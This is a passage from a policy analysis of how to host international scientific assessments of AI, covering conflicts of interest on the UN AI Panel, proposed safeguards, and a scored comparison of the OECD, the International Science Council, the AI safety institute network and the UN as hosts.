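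Four of the Panel's members work mainly for large American technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the Panel can shield its experts from company influence with these members on it, and notes that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

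None of the four works for OpenAI, the subject of the Panel's first brief. But Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so a Microsoft employee could have a reason to go easy on it. Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, so their employees could have a reason to be hard on it. A recusal rule that covered only a member's own employer would miss both conflicts.

Other international bodies handle declarations of interests in different ways. Tucker and colleagues compare the European Medicines Agency, which puts individual forms in a searchable database, with the World Health Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN Panel publish individual, itemised declarations, because the Panel itself warns about the concentration of power in a few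 AI firms.

Tucker and colleagues also reported that the Preliminary Report names the Panel's donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

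### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on OpenAI, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation by Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Ahmed reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

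The UN's defence appears to rest on its checks before appointment. Kahl wrote in November that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and had agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. He presented this as an example of managing conflicts well. If the UN did this, the safeguards were in place before the investigation. But they also predate the Panel's choice of OpenAI as the subject of its first brief, so a tie that seemed harmless in February could have become important by September.

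An acknowledged conflict of interest does not prove that anyone softened a finding, and the brief was critical of OpenAI. The harder problem is that outsiders could not judge for themselves. According to Tucker and colleagues, the Panel had not published individual declarations of interest as of July, so readers could not look up the ties that Ahmed described.

Ties to funders are also easy to miss. Suppose a foundation owns shares in an AI company and pays for a professor's laboratory. The professor has never worked for the company or owned its shares, but depends on a donor that profits when the company does well. A disclosure form should therefore ask who funds a member's research and whether those funders have invested in companies the body assesses.

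The host can also create conflicts of interest. Kahl describes two British payments to organisations Bengio founded. In 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract with Mila, awarded without competition, for work on the International AI Safety Report. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, for a project he leads. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board.

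The government has explained part of this. It needed researchers and writers who answered to the Chair, and Mila could employ them. The advisory board has no role in choosing individual grants, and LawZero's grant goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. But when a member of the House of Lords asked what interests the board's members had declared and what recusal rules applied, the published answer addressed neither. Kahl is concerned that each institution checks its own decision and none has to show that it considered the decisions together. He makes no allegation against Bengio.

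### Keeping the expertise without the conflict

The argument for including industry members is that excluding everyone with industry ties would exclude much of the expertise. How much depends on what counts as a tie. Excluding the four employees of large American firms would remove a tenth of the Panel. According to the UN's short biographies, at least seven other members work for, run or helped to found a company, not counting Ressa and her news site. Excluding those seven as well would remove more than a quarter of the Panel.

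The wider ban would also apply to people the Panel needs for other reasons. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Lelapa AI, and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde runs the company CoastGIS. If research grants counted as ties, the ban could cover many of the professors too, since companies fund much AI research.

The defence is therefore a convincing argument against banning all ties, but a weaker one for giving company employees a vote on the findings. The resolution already allows the Panel to consult outside experts informally, so the Panel could consult a Google DeepMind researcher without giving that researcher a seat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a compromise in which the core group of experts would have no industry or government ties, and each working group would include at most three experts with industry ties. Across the UN Panel's seven working groups, that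 would still allow up to 21 experts with industry ties.

When company employees sit on a panel, readers may not know whether to trust even their reasonable remarks. At the launch of the brief, a journalist asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral, who works for Google, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for large technology firms, also called for a calmer debate, so there is no reason to think Barral was speaking for Google. A sceptical reader could still discount her comment because of her employer.

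In a permanent body, current employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI should advise on and review findings but not approve them. The same should apply to anyone with a large financial stake in those companies, including professors who hold shares. Members with smaller ties could stay, provided they published them and withdrew from work where a tie was relevant. The body would lose some inside knowledge during drafting, but could recover part of it through reviewers and a trusted intermediary for company data.

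### A checklist of safeguards

1. Published disclosures. Every scientist and senior member of staff lists employers, shares, research funders and government posts in a public register, and updates the entry within 30 days of a change. The safeguard has failed if a journalist finds an important tie that is missing from the register.

2. Recusal. A standing committee, with a majority from outside the body, decides who must stand aside each time the scientists choose a new subject. It considers employers, their competitors and major funders, and it publishes its decisions. A year without a single recusal, on a panel whose register lists employees of the companies it assesses, is a sign that the committee is not doing its job.

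3. A record of comments. The secretariat publishes every comment from a government, company or host, together with the authors' reply. If a finding changes between the last draft and the published report and no comment or author's note explains why, someone has gone around the record.

4. A fixed term for the head. The head serves one five-year term, and dismissal needs written reasons and the scientists' agreement. Warning signs are a sudden resignation after an unwelcome report, or an acting head who is still in the post after six months.

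5. A right to publish without the host's consent. The scientists set the release date, hold the final file and can post it on a website that the host does not control. The right has failed if the host asks for changes after sign-off and the release date then slips.

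## Setting criteria for a host and scoring the candidates

Some hosts would accept these safeguards more readily than others, so the founders need a way to compare candidates before negotiating with any of them. UN bodies have rarely done this openly. UNFCCC's *Steps and time frames to conduct an open and competitive bidding process* (2013) reviewed how they had chosen hosts and found only one case close to an open competition, the Climate Technology Centre, which helps developing countries obtain climate technology. Governments invited offers to host IPBES but apparently published no criteria for evaluating them. A small group of delegates discussed the choice before the plenary agreed to it.

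A 1994 note for the Convention on Biological Diversity suggested a sensible order for choosing a host: first identify suitable organisations by their general attributes, then ask which are interested, then judge their offers against further criteria. The four criteria that Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024 suit the early stage, since the organisations they rated had not yet decided whether they wanted to host the secretariat. Hiring speed, cost and ease of exit depend more on what a host offers, so they suit the later stage.

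### Four criteria and the questions behind them

Competence means having the resources, connections, expertise and experience to do the work. Most large organisations would claim all of these, so the founders should ask for records. These should show how many yearly expert reports the organisation has published in the past five years and how many came out on time. They should also show how many of its staff can judge a technical paper on AI, which AI companies have given it unpublished data, and how much money for the new office is already in signed pledges.

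Independence means drawing on several governments and companies without letting any group or viewpoint dominate the work. A host's score on this criterion depends on who can appoint and dismiss the head of the secretariat, whether anyone outside the scientific team can change the text after sign-off, and what share of the host's money comes from its largest funder. It also depends on whether a finding could embarrass the host by casting doubt on its own AI policies. The OECD, for example, has piloted a scheme in which AI companies report on how they follow a voluntary G7 code of conduct, and an assessment might conclude that such reports reveal very little.

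Robustness is the ability to keep working properly while the host, its members or its funders are in a political or commercial dispute, even one unrelated to the findings. In 2026, IPCC scientists kept control of their chapters while governments held up the panel's budget over a timetable, so the IPCC's problem that year was robustness more than independence. Assessors can judge a host's robustness by asking who can veto its budget and what the office may spend if nobody approves one. They can also ask whether a dispute among members has stopped any of the host's programmes in the past ten years, and for how long, and how many months the work could continue after the largest funder left.

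Global inclusiveness means participation and support from a broad and diverse group of countries. For Pouget and colleagues, that group includes at least the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI. A candidate's score should depend on whether Chinese and American experts can both take part, as writers as well as reviewers, and whether they can get visas for the meetings. It should also depend on whether the host can pay for experts from countries outside its membership, and on how many low-income countries have a say in its decisions.

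### Speed, cost and exit

Pouget and colleagues mention that a new process needs time to hire staff, but they do not score hosts on this. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a later article that summarises their proposals, calls time the biggest challenge and notes that the IPCC took almost ten years to set up and published its first report two years later.

The founders should score hiring speed separately, because a competent organisation can still be slow to hire. Suppose a scientific officer resigns at the end of the second month of the reporting year, just before drafting starts. If the host takes seven months to fill the post, the replacement arrives as the review closes, after the work that most needed an extra person. The founders should ask each candidate for the median time between advertising a post and the new employee's first day, and whether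 the secretariat may hire on short contracts without approval from headquarters.

Cost matters because the office will pay its host every year out of money that could otherwise pay for staff. When the UN convention on desertification considered a new home for its Global Mechanism, a body that helps raise money for affected countries, it separated the one-off cost of moving from the yearly overhead. The same distinction would help here. A host fee of 5 per cent instead of 13 would save the office $2.4 million over five years, so the host with the lower fee would cost less over that period only if moving there cost less than $2.4 million extra.

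Founders can compare candidates' prices only if every candidate prices the same work. UNFCCC's *Report on the evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2012) reports that evaluators divided each bid's score by its yearly budget in millions of dollars. The leading bid's budget rose from $10 million in the first year to $30 million by the fifth, so its ratio fell from 8.13 to 2.71. Its two rivals had ratios of 7.12 and 4.06, which made the leading bid the best value of the three in the first year and the worst by the fifth. The evaluators decided that the ratio could not affect the ranking. Founders of an AI office can avoid this problem by asking every candidate to price the same 15 posts, meetings and translations over five years.

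The host country may also reduce the secretariat's costs. According to WCL, an environmental campaign group, 16 of 19 governments that host the secretariats of environmental treaties pay all the costs of the secretariats' premises. The founders should score such an offer separately from the host organisation, because another organisation in the same country might receive it too.

Ease of exit is worth scoring because the other ratings are partly forecasts, and some will be wrong. A host that is easy to leave is a safer choice when its competence is unproven. UN inspectors suggested moving the Global Mechanism in 2009, but governments did not expect to decide on a new home until late 2013. An AI office stuck with an unsuitable host for that long would publish at least four yearly reports there. The Climate Technology Centre's host received an initial term of five years, which gave governments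 a fixed date to reconsider. The score can reflect how much notice each side must give and whether the staff, the archive and the reserve can move with the office.

### The ratings from 2024

Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates, including the International Science Council, a nongovernmental organisation that brings together national and international scientific bodies.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
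|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The OECD rates strongly for competence because it has a long record of yearly expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and has worked on AI. It rates lower on the other criteria because its 38 member governments decide by consensus, had begun to disagree about advanced AI, and do not include China.

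The Council is the most independent of the three, since no government runs it, and its members come from many regions. But it had only recently expanded its work on AI and would need outside money to produce a yearly report. It was also unclear whether it would have as much leverage with companies as a government body.

The institutes have technical staff and close contacts with industry, but in 2024 they were young, varied in size and had no settled way of working together. Governments created them to oversee companies, and they remain subject to domestic politics. NIST (2026), for example, stated that the American member would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

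The paper describes its August 2024 ratings as "initial indications", and parts of the table may be out of date. The institutes' network, for instance, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The table omits the United Nations because the paper recommended that the UN run a separate report with more government involvement.

The scores are also relative. "Strong" on independence means that the Council compares well with the other candidates, but it could still be too dependent on its donors to be a suitable host.

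Some facts affect a candidate's rating on two criteria. The network's members are few and friendly with one another, so it rates strongly for robustness but weakly for inclusiveness. If China joined, the inclusiveness rating would rise, but the robustness rating might fall. The Council's lack of secure funding lowers both its competence and its robustness, so one large set of pledges could improve both.

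### Adding up the scores

Let weak = 1, mixed = 2 and strong = 3. "Uncertain" could turn out to be any of these, so it becomes an unknown, *U*, between 1 and 3. Counting it as 2 would make the doubt disappear from the total. At equal weights:

- OECD: 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9
- International Science Council: *U* + 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 + *U*
- Network of institutes: *U* + 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 + *U*

The Council therefore scores between 9 and 11 and the network between 7 and 9. The OECD can tie with the Council but cannot outscore it. The network's *U* is a separate unknown from the Council's, and even if it takes its highest value, the network only ties with the OECD.

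Equal weights are themselves a choice. A founder who thinks that an incompetent host would make the other qualities worthless might give competence a larger weight, *w*, and leave the others at 1. The OECD then scores 3*w* + 6 and the Council *Uw* + 8, so the OECD wins only when

**(3 − *U*)*w* > 2**

The left side is the OECD's lead on competence. The 2 on the right is the Council's combined lead on independence and inclusiveness.

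| Council's competence (*U*) | Council's total at equal weights | Weight on competence at which the OECD wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | 9 | More than 1 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | More than 1.33 |
| 2 (mixed) | 10 | More than 2 |
| 2.5 | 10.5 | More than 4 |
| 3 (strong) | 11 | None |

If competence counts for half of the total and the other three criteria for a sixth each (*w* = 3), the OECD scores higher than the Council when *U* is below about 2.3. The choice between them therefore depends on how well the Council could do the work, which is unknown, and how much competence should count, which is a value judgement. Robustness doesn't affect the choice because both have the same rating.

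The founders can investigate the unknown by asking the Council for a budget backed by signed pledges, the names of the people who would run the office, and letters from AI companies willing to share data. More evidence won't settle the value judgement, and anyone who sets *w* after seeing the ratings can pick the winner. For the Climate Technology Centre, governments fixed the weights in December 2011, a month before they called for bids. Six evaluators, three from developed and three from developing countries, scored the bids independently before comparing their assessments.

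The added criteria could easily change the result. If each candidate also received 1 to 3 points each for speed, cost and exit, the OECD would win at equal weights whenever its combined lead on those three exceeded *U* − 1. If the Council's competence is rated mixed, a lead of two points would be enough. The arithmetic also assumes that the step from weak to mixed matters as much as the step from mixed to strong. This is doubtful for inclusiveness, since a report may lose much of its purpose if one of the two leading AI powers rejects it.

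### American and Chinese participation as a pass-or-fail test

When scores are added together, a high score on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. The rules for evaluating bids to host the Climate Technology Centre guarded against this by requiring 60 per cent overall and at least 50 per cent in each of seven categories. Only three of the eight bids evaluated passed, according to the UNFCCC evaluation. The 2024 paper's minimum for inclusiveness can serve the same purpose. It does not name the countries most involved in advanced AI, but any list of them would include the United States and China.

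If participation means belonging to the host, the OECD fails because China is not a member. The network also fails, because its ten members include the United States but not China, according to AISI (2026). The Council probably passes. Its members include the US National Academies, and its wide membership makes a Chinese member likely, though the founders should confirm that it has one. The Council would then be the only candidate left, so it would win whatever weight competence had, even with *w* = 5 and *U* = 1, when the OECD would otherwise beat it by 21 points to 13.

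That reading is probably too strict. The main host of the International AI Safety Report belongs to a network that does not include China, yet scientists from both China and the United States worked on the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list writers from Harvard, Stanford and Princeton, one from Beijing-based Concordia AI, and two senior advisers from China's Tsinghua University.

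The empty American seat on that report's advisory panel shows the danger of instead requiring both governments to take part, since either could then disqualify any host by staying away. A better test is whether both countries have equal access that the host cannot withdraw at will. Their experts should be eligible for every scientific role, including chair, and their governments should be able to nominate advisers and see drafts on the same day as everyone else. Whether a government uses these rights can affect a host's inclusiveness score without deciding whether the host passes.

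| Meaning of participation | OECD | International Science Council | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries belong to the host | Fails | Probably passes | Fails |
| Both have equal access in writing | Undecided until it offers terms | Likely for experts; governments would need an advisory panel | Undecided until it offers terms |

Under the equal-access test, the OECD could become a candidate again if it invited China to join its AI work on an equal footing. The choice would then depend on *U* and *w* again. China already has "Key Partner" status at the OECD, but Pouget and colleagues doubted that it would receive such an invitation.

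Founders should repeat the test before signing and at every renewal, because a host that passes today might not pass next year. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). A month later, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a draft letter in which the US would warn 35 signatories of its statement on AI that they could not be part of both the American and the Chinese groupings. It was unclear when Washington would send the letter or whether it would change the text, and neither grouping exists to assess scientific evidence. But Japan, Australia and South Korea belong to the American-led Pax Silica group as well as to the OECD and the network of institutes. If governments began to treat a host as part of one bloc, experts from the other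 might find it hard to accept an invitation.

The criteria should also set a minimum for competence. Otherwise, the Council could win because it was the only candidate to pass on participation, and then prove too weak to produce a good report. With a minimum for both, there might be no suitable host, and the founders would have to improve a candidate. The Council needs money, more experience with AI and better access to companies. Several donors could supply the money, and experienced staff from the current secretariat could bring some of the experience and access. Securing equal terms for China at the OECD looks harder, because it would probably require the consent of all 38 member governments.

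## Judging the United Nations as host

Pouget and colleagues left the United Nations out of their ratings because they expected an expert report on advanced AI to be worse if the UN hosted it. They thought the UN was unlikely to match the technical depth of a dedicated organisation, and it had no staff as knowledgeable as those of the British institute behind the first report. Its members would also want it to cover many other AI subjects, which would leave less money and attention for the most advanced systems. Running an expert report alongside a political process could also compromise the experts' independence.

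Pouget and colleagues conceded that if the world could sustain only one assessment, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

The paper advised the UN to copy the IPCC. Governments and scientists would write the report together over several years, and it would cover AI's benefits as well as a wide range of risks. The paper warned against a technical process led by scientists under the UN, which might dilute the content on risk and still fail to win governments' commitment.

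### What the UN built instead

The UN followed only the advice about breadth. It created a panel of 40 independent experts who report every year and can publish without any government's consent. The Panel's first year provides some evidence on whether the 2024 warnings were right.

The wide agenda is a problem. When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, thirty countries spoke in their own name, according to the United Nations transcript, and many raised a subject of their own. Nepal asked about renewable energy for data centres, Latvia about neglected languages, Bangladesh about jobs in garment-making and outsourcing, and the United Arab Emirates about people with disabilities. At the same meeting, Bengio said the report dealt only "very briefly" with AI systems that design their own successors, and that the subject deserved more. A specialist report on advanced AI would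 probably give it a chapter. The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident later covered a related risk, the loss of human control, in more depth.

The fear that a UN report would play down the risks has held up less well. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the Preliminary Report warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The report's critics, including Tucker and colleagues, mostly complained that it gave such dangers too much prominence. Salvaggio argued that Bengio's concern with existential risk had shaped the report's definition of AI, and that warnings of catastrophe work as free advertising for the industry. He also objected that the case studies took their harms mainly from language models and their benefits from other kinds of AI. The need for consensus may have softened the report's wording, as Ressa suggested, but the report still addressed catastrophic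 risk.

Governments put political pressure on the Panel. A bloc of developing countries asked for "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China also wanted practical ones. India and Switzerland told the Panel to stay out of policy. Bengio replied that the Panel would make no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. He could settle the matter in a few sentences because no government had to approve the text. Under the process Pouget and colleagues recommended, the same argument could have continued throughout the drafting.

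### A secretariat from three UN bodies

Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinate the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The ITU (the UN agency for telecommunications) and UNESCO (its agency for education, science and culture) supply some of the staff, and the secretariat can also draw on other parts of the UN. In its FAQ on the Panel, the UN limits the secretariat to an "enabling" role but does not say how many staff it has.

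Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the limit works. In June the British delegate asked how Panel members and non-members had shared the drafting. Ressa had already mentioned "clear and limited roles" for the people who support the Panel, and she described the drafting as collective. But neither co-chair explained during the meeting what non-members had written, if anything.

The arrangement reflects governments' distrust of the UN's competing agencies. Oweke writes that these agencies lobby governments for positions that strengthen one agency at another's expense, and that some of their procedural advice rests on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments wanted to use the wider expertise of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that work on AI, instead of relying on the technology office alone.

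The resulting compromise has one office coordinate while its rivals contribute staff. This prevents any agency from controlling the secretariat alone, but the rivalry continues within it. If the scientists found that technical standards the ITU helped write had made AI no safer, an officer on loan from the ITU would have to help prepare a chapter that could harm the agency they will return to.

The three bodies that staff the Panel's office also reviewed the candidates for membership, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They also help run the Global Dialogue, the political meeting that receives the Panel's report. At its opening ceremony in July, the host introduced their heads as leaders of the "joint secretariat entities", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. There is no sign that the three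 bodies have misused these roles. But at the opening, Guterres presented the Panel, the Dialogue and a separate AI summit in Geneva as "part of an integrated UN effort", according to UN records. That description makes it harder to convince a sceptical government that the Panel is independent of the UN.

### The vote on the Panel's members

The United States was already sceptical and had voted against the Panel's proposed members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, but 72 of its 193 members did not take part. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

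The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. She said the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members. Washington preferred to work with "like-minded nations".

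The Panel cannot set rules and refuses to recommend them, so the charge of dictating doesn't fit. Authoritarian governments also have few obvious ways to control it. Two of its 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian, no member can veto the majority's view, and two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, have the same rights as the other members. The complaint about selection has more substance. The FAQ lists criteria such as expertise, geography and gender balance, but does not explain how the three UN bodies and the Secretary-General reduced 2,600 applicants to 40.

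Supporters answered mainly that every country needs access to the same evidence. Guterres said the Panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. At the June briefing, Morocco's delegate pointed out that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. Brazil called the UN the most legitimate forum for discussing AI, and Britain welcomed the Panel as a source of independent scientific insight. China backed a leading role for the UN. The United States did not speak, and China's support is unlikely to have reassured it.

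### UNSCEAR's experience as a small office inside the UN

The UN has housed a small scientific office for far longer. UNSCEAR, its committee on the effects of radiation, dates from 1955, and both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to it from the start. The UN Environment Programme provides the secretariat, which works in Vienna rather than at the programme's headquarters in Nairobi.

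UNSCEAR kept working throughout the Cold War, so the UN can evidently sustain scientific work that rival powers both accept. The UN was much worse at staffing the committee. Having only one scientific post had delayed the committee's work, and the UN eventually added a second. That was a large increase for UNSCEAR, but two posts would not cover even the five scientific officers in the plan for a yearly AI report.

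The shortage probably lasted so long because nobody who controlled the budget suffered from it. Radiation is a minor subject for an environment programme, and the General Assembly could wait another year for a study. An AI office under the same arrangement would need its posts written into the UN budget from the start, since a yearly report could fail before the Assembly noticed the office was too small.

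Pouget and colleagues considered UNSCEAR as a model and thought it would suit AI less well. UNSCEAR has 31 member countries, studies a fairly stable science, and does not address safety standards or the economic benefits of nuclear technology. The UN Panel shares an important feature with UNSCEAR in that governments do not approve its findings. But AI changes much faster than radiation science, and the Panel's mandate requires it to assess economic opportunities. The Panel therefore needs more staff than UNSCEAR and will probably face more lobbying.

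### Four possible homes within the UN system

A permanent office could stay with the current group of agencies or move to one of them.

| Home | What it offers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat, New York | Close contact with the General Assembly and national delegations | The Secretary-General appoints senior staff and campaigns on AI policy |
| ITU, Geneva | Engineers and long experience of technical standards | Companies are paying members of the agency |
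| UNESCO, Paris | Experience in science, education and ethics | The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026 |
| Joint unit | Wider expertise, with no agency in sole control | Several employers, each able to recall its staff |

UNESCO is the weakest choice. American scientists could still work on a report there, but the US government would have no vote on UNESCO's budget or leadership and would have another reason to ignore the findings. An assessment might also find that UNESCO's own 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is ineffective.

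Both the United States and China belong to the ITU, and its technical staff would probably understand AI better than generalists at UN headquarters in New York. However, companies pay to join the ITU, and it runs a yearly summit, AI for Good, that promotes uses of AI. The secretariat should take no money from AI companies, so it would be awkward for its host to depend partly on their fees.

The UN Secretariat could place the office inside a broader AI Office or set it up as a separate unit that works only for the Panel. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body proposed a small AI Office to assist all the UN's new AI initiatives, according to a United Nations press release. These included a fund, a standards exchange and a data framework, so the scientists would have shared their staff with several policy programmes. A separate unit would be safer, and it could use the UN Secretariat's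 payroll and legal status without reporting to the technology office.

This separate unit is the best available option. All its core staff would have the same employer, which would remove the main weakness of the current joint arrangement, and the ITU and UNESCO could still lend specialists for individual chapters. The unit could be based outside New York, because the UN Secretariat also has offices in Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi. The UN General Assembly resolution requires the Dialogue to alternate between New York and Geneva, so neither city would always be convenient for presenting the report.

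### Barbados and the call for independent oversight

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. At the end of the summit, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", according to a UN News story republished by allAfrica (2026).

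Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which would give the Panel better evidence. The next day he repeated his case to the Security Council and asked for "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

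His proposals may well be right, but they make the UN a less neutral host. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the Panel had discussed a brief on AI governance instruments and how well they work. If such a brief found that common testing standards achieved little, it would undermine the UN's most prominent AI policy. Guterres told the Panel's members in March that they were independent of any institution, "including the United Nations" (Guterres, 2026, *AI panel races against time*), but their staff work under the envoy who leads the UN's AI policy.

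The timing of the Panel's briefs shows how close its work can come to the Secretary-General's. The brief on OpenAI appeared while heads of government were in New York. Another, on building countries' capacity to use and test AI, came out the day before the Barbados summit, where Guterres cited it to support helping countries test AI systems in their own languages. Nothing suggests that he asked for either brief, and releasing them before large meetings gives them an audience. But if every brief is released this way, readers may begin to see the Panel as the Secretary-General's research department.

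The call for oversight also makes the American objection stronger than it was in February. The Panel still cannot dictate anything, but the UN now wants someone to evaluate and oversee the leading companies' models. If governments agree, they should give that work to an office other than the Panel's secretariat. Companies would be less willing to share data with a secretariat that also supervised them, and the Panel could not credibly assess an oversight system that its own staff ran.

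### Rating the UN on the four criteria

The UN's record on competence is mixed. The Panel published a broad report in under five months and followed it with briefs on a fast-moving incident and on capacity-building. The United Nations transcript suggests that volunteers did much of the organising. Ressa said members had spent far more time on the work than expected, and Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. The technical depth comes mostly from the members and outside sources, since the UN still has nothing like the British institute's staff or its access to unreleased models.

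The evidence on independence is also mixed. The Panel controls its text and has published findings that embarrassed a leading AI company. But the UN has its own AI policy to defend, and the Panel does not choose the people who run its office.

Robustness is weak for now. The Panel has survived the opposition of the most important AI power, and no government has stopped or delayed a publication. It could still run into trouble over funding, which depends on donors and a UN short of cash, or at the General Assembly's coming review. The UN also openly disagrees with its largest member. In September, Guterres raised the alarm about AI risk soon after President Trump had played it down, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). UNSCEAR's history suggests that a UN committee can survive such disputes for decades, but may have to do so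 with very few staff.

The UN is strongest on global inclusiveness. Ressa counted 33 countries among the Panel's 40 members. Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That increase mostly reflects the growth of AI, but it also shows how many governments now want to discuss AI at the UN.

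The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it harder for governments to agree on anything of substance. This problem affects the Panel less because governments do not negotiate its text. The UN also passes the test of American and Chinese participation, since both countries are members and experts from both sit on the Panel with equal rights. That participation means less because the American government has refused to support the Panel, but the UN has not excluded the United States.

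Scored the same way as the other candidates, the UN gets 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 8. That is one point below both the OECD's score and the lowest possible score of the International Science Council. The ratings for those two organisations date from 2024, so a one-point gap means little. The UN could also close it fairly easily. If the General Assembly gave the Panel its own budget, robustness would rise to mixed and the total to 9. A separate unit whose head the scientists had agreed to could then raise independence to strong and the total to 10.

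These improvements would strengthen the case for choosing the UN if only one report could continue. But Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report's synthesis of risks and impacts, and that the Preliminary Report cites it. If the UN's report became the only one, the Panel would lose an important source and have to do much of that specialist work itself.

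## Judging hosts outside the United Nations

For a specialist report on advanced AI to continue alongside the UN's, another organisation has to take over its secretariat from Britain. Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts in August 2024, but some of their reasons no longer hold. The American AI safety institute has since changed its name twice and stopped publishing its test results, and China has founded an AI organisation.

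### The OECD's reports and its work on AI

The OECD collects statistics, compares policies and drafts standards on subjects from tax to schooling. In 2024 it had 38 member countries, most of them rich, and several others, including Brazil and Indonesia, were negotiating to join. Members pay assessed contributions that depend mainly on the size of their economies. The United States pays roughly a fifth of the core budget, so part of any money the OECD gave the office would count towards the limit on American contributions.

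The OECD's best-known regular report is the *Economic Outlook*, which forecasts the world economy. It also publishes a yearly agricultural outlook with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, so it has experience of producing a report jointly with a UN body. These publications show that the OECD can meet deadlines, but they are limited evidence of its suitability as a host, because its own staff write much of the text and its Secretary-General takes responsibility for publication. The OECD has much less experience of reports that outside scientists control, and it would have to promise not to edit this one.

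The OECD has been active on AI for longer than the other candidates. Its members adopted AI principles in 2019, and its observatory tracks how countries put them into practice. Its network of AI experts includes people from governments, universities, civil society and industry, although Pouget and colleagues could not tell how much work the network could take on.

The OECD has regular contact with AI companies through the G7 reporting scheme it runs, but the companies send it voluntary descriptions of their policies, which are much less useful to an assessment than unpublished test results. Political interest in the scheme may also be fading. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments updated the scheme in May 2026, but that the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the process behind it.

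The "mixed" rating for the OECD's robustness still looks right. The OECD was not among the 66 organisations that President Trump decided to leave in January 2026, but a year earlier he had declared that the global tax deal negotiated there had no force in the United States. Many developing countries felt that rich countries had dominated the same negotiations, and they took the subject to the UN. An AI office at the OECD could face opposition from both the United States and developing countries, even if neither objected to the office's own work.

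### Why the Global Partnership on AI gave up its independence

The OECD has already absorbed one international AI body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). GPAI grew out of a 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. American officials held back at first because they feared it would add bureaucracy and slow down the technology. GPAI, which started work in June 2020, was looser than the panel first proposed. The United States had joined shortly before the start, partly to counter China.

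GPAI ran AI research projects and tried to connect theory with practice. By 2024 its members were 28 countries and the European Union. Its secretariat was at the OECD from the beginning, while centres in Montreal and Paris supported its experts, mainly with money from the Canadian and French authorities. In July 2024 its members agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI work and keep the GPAI name.

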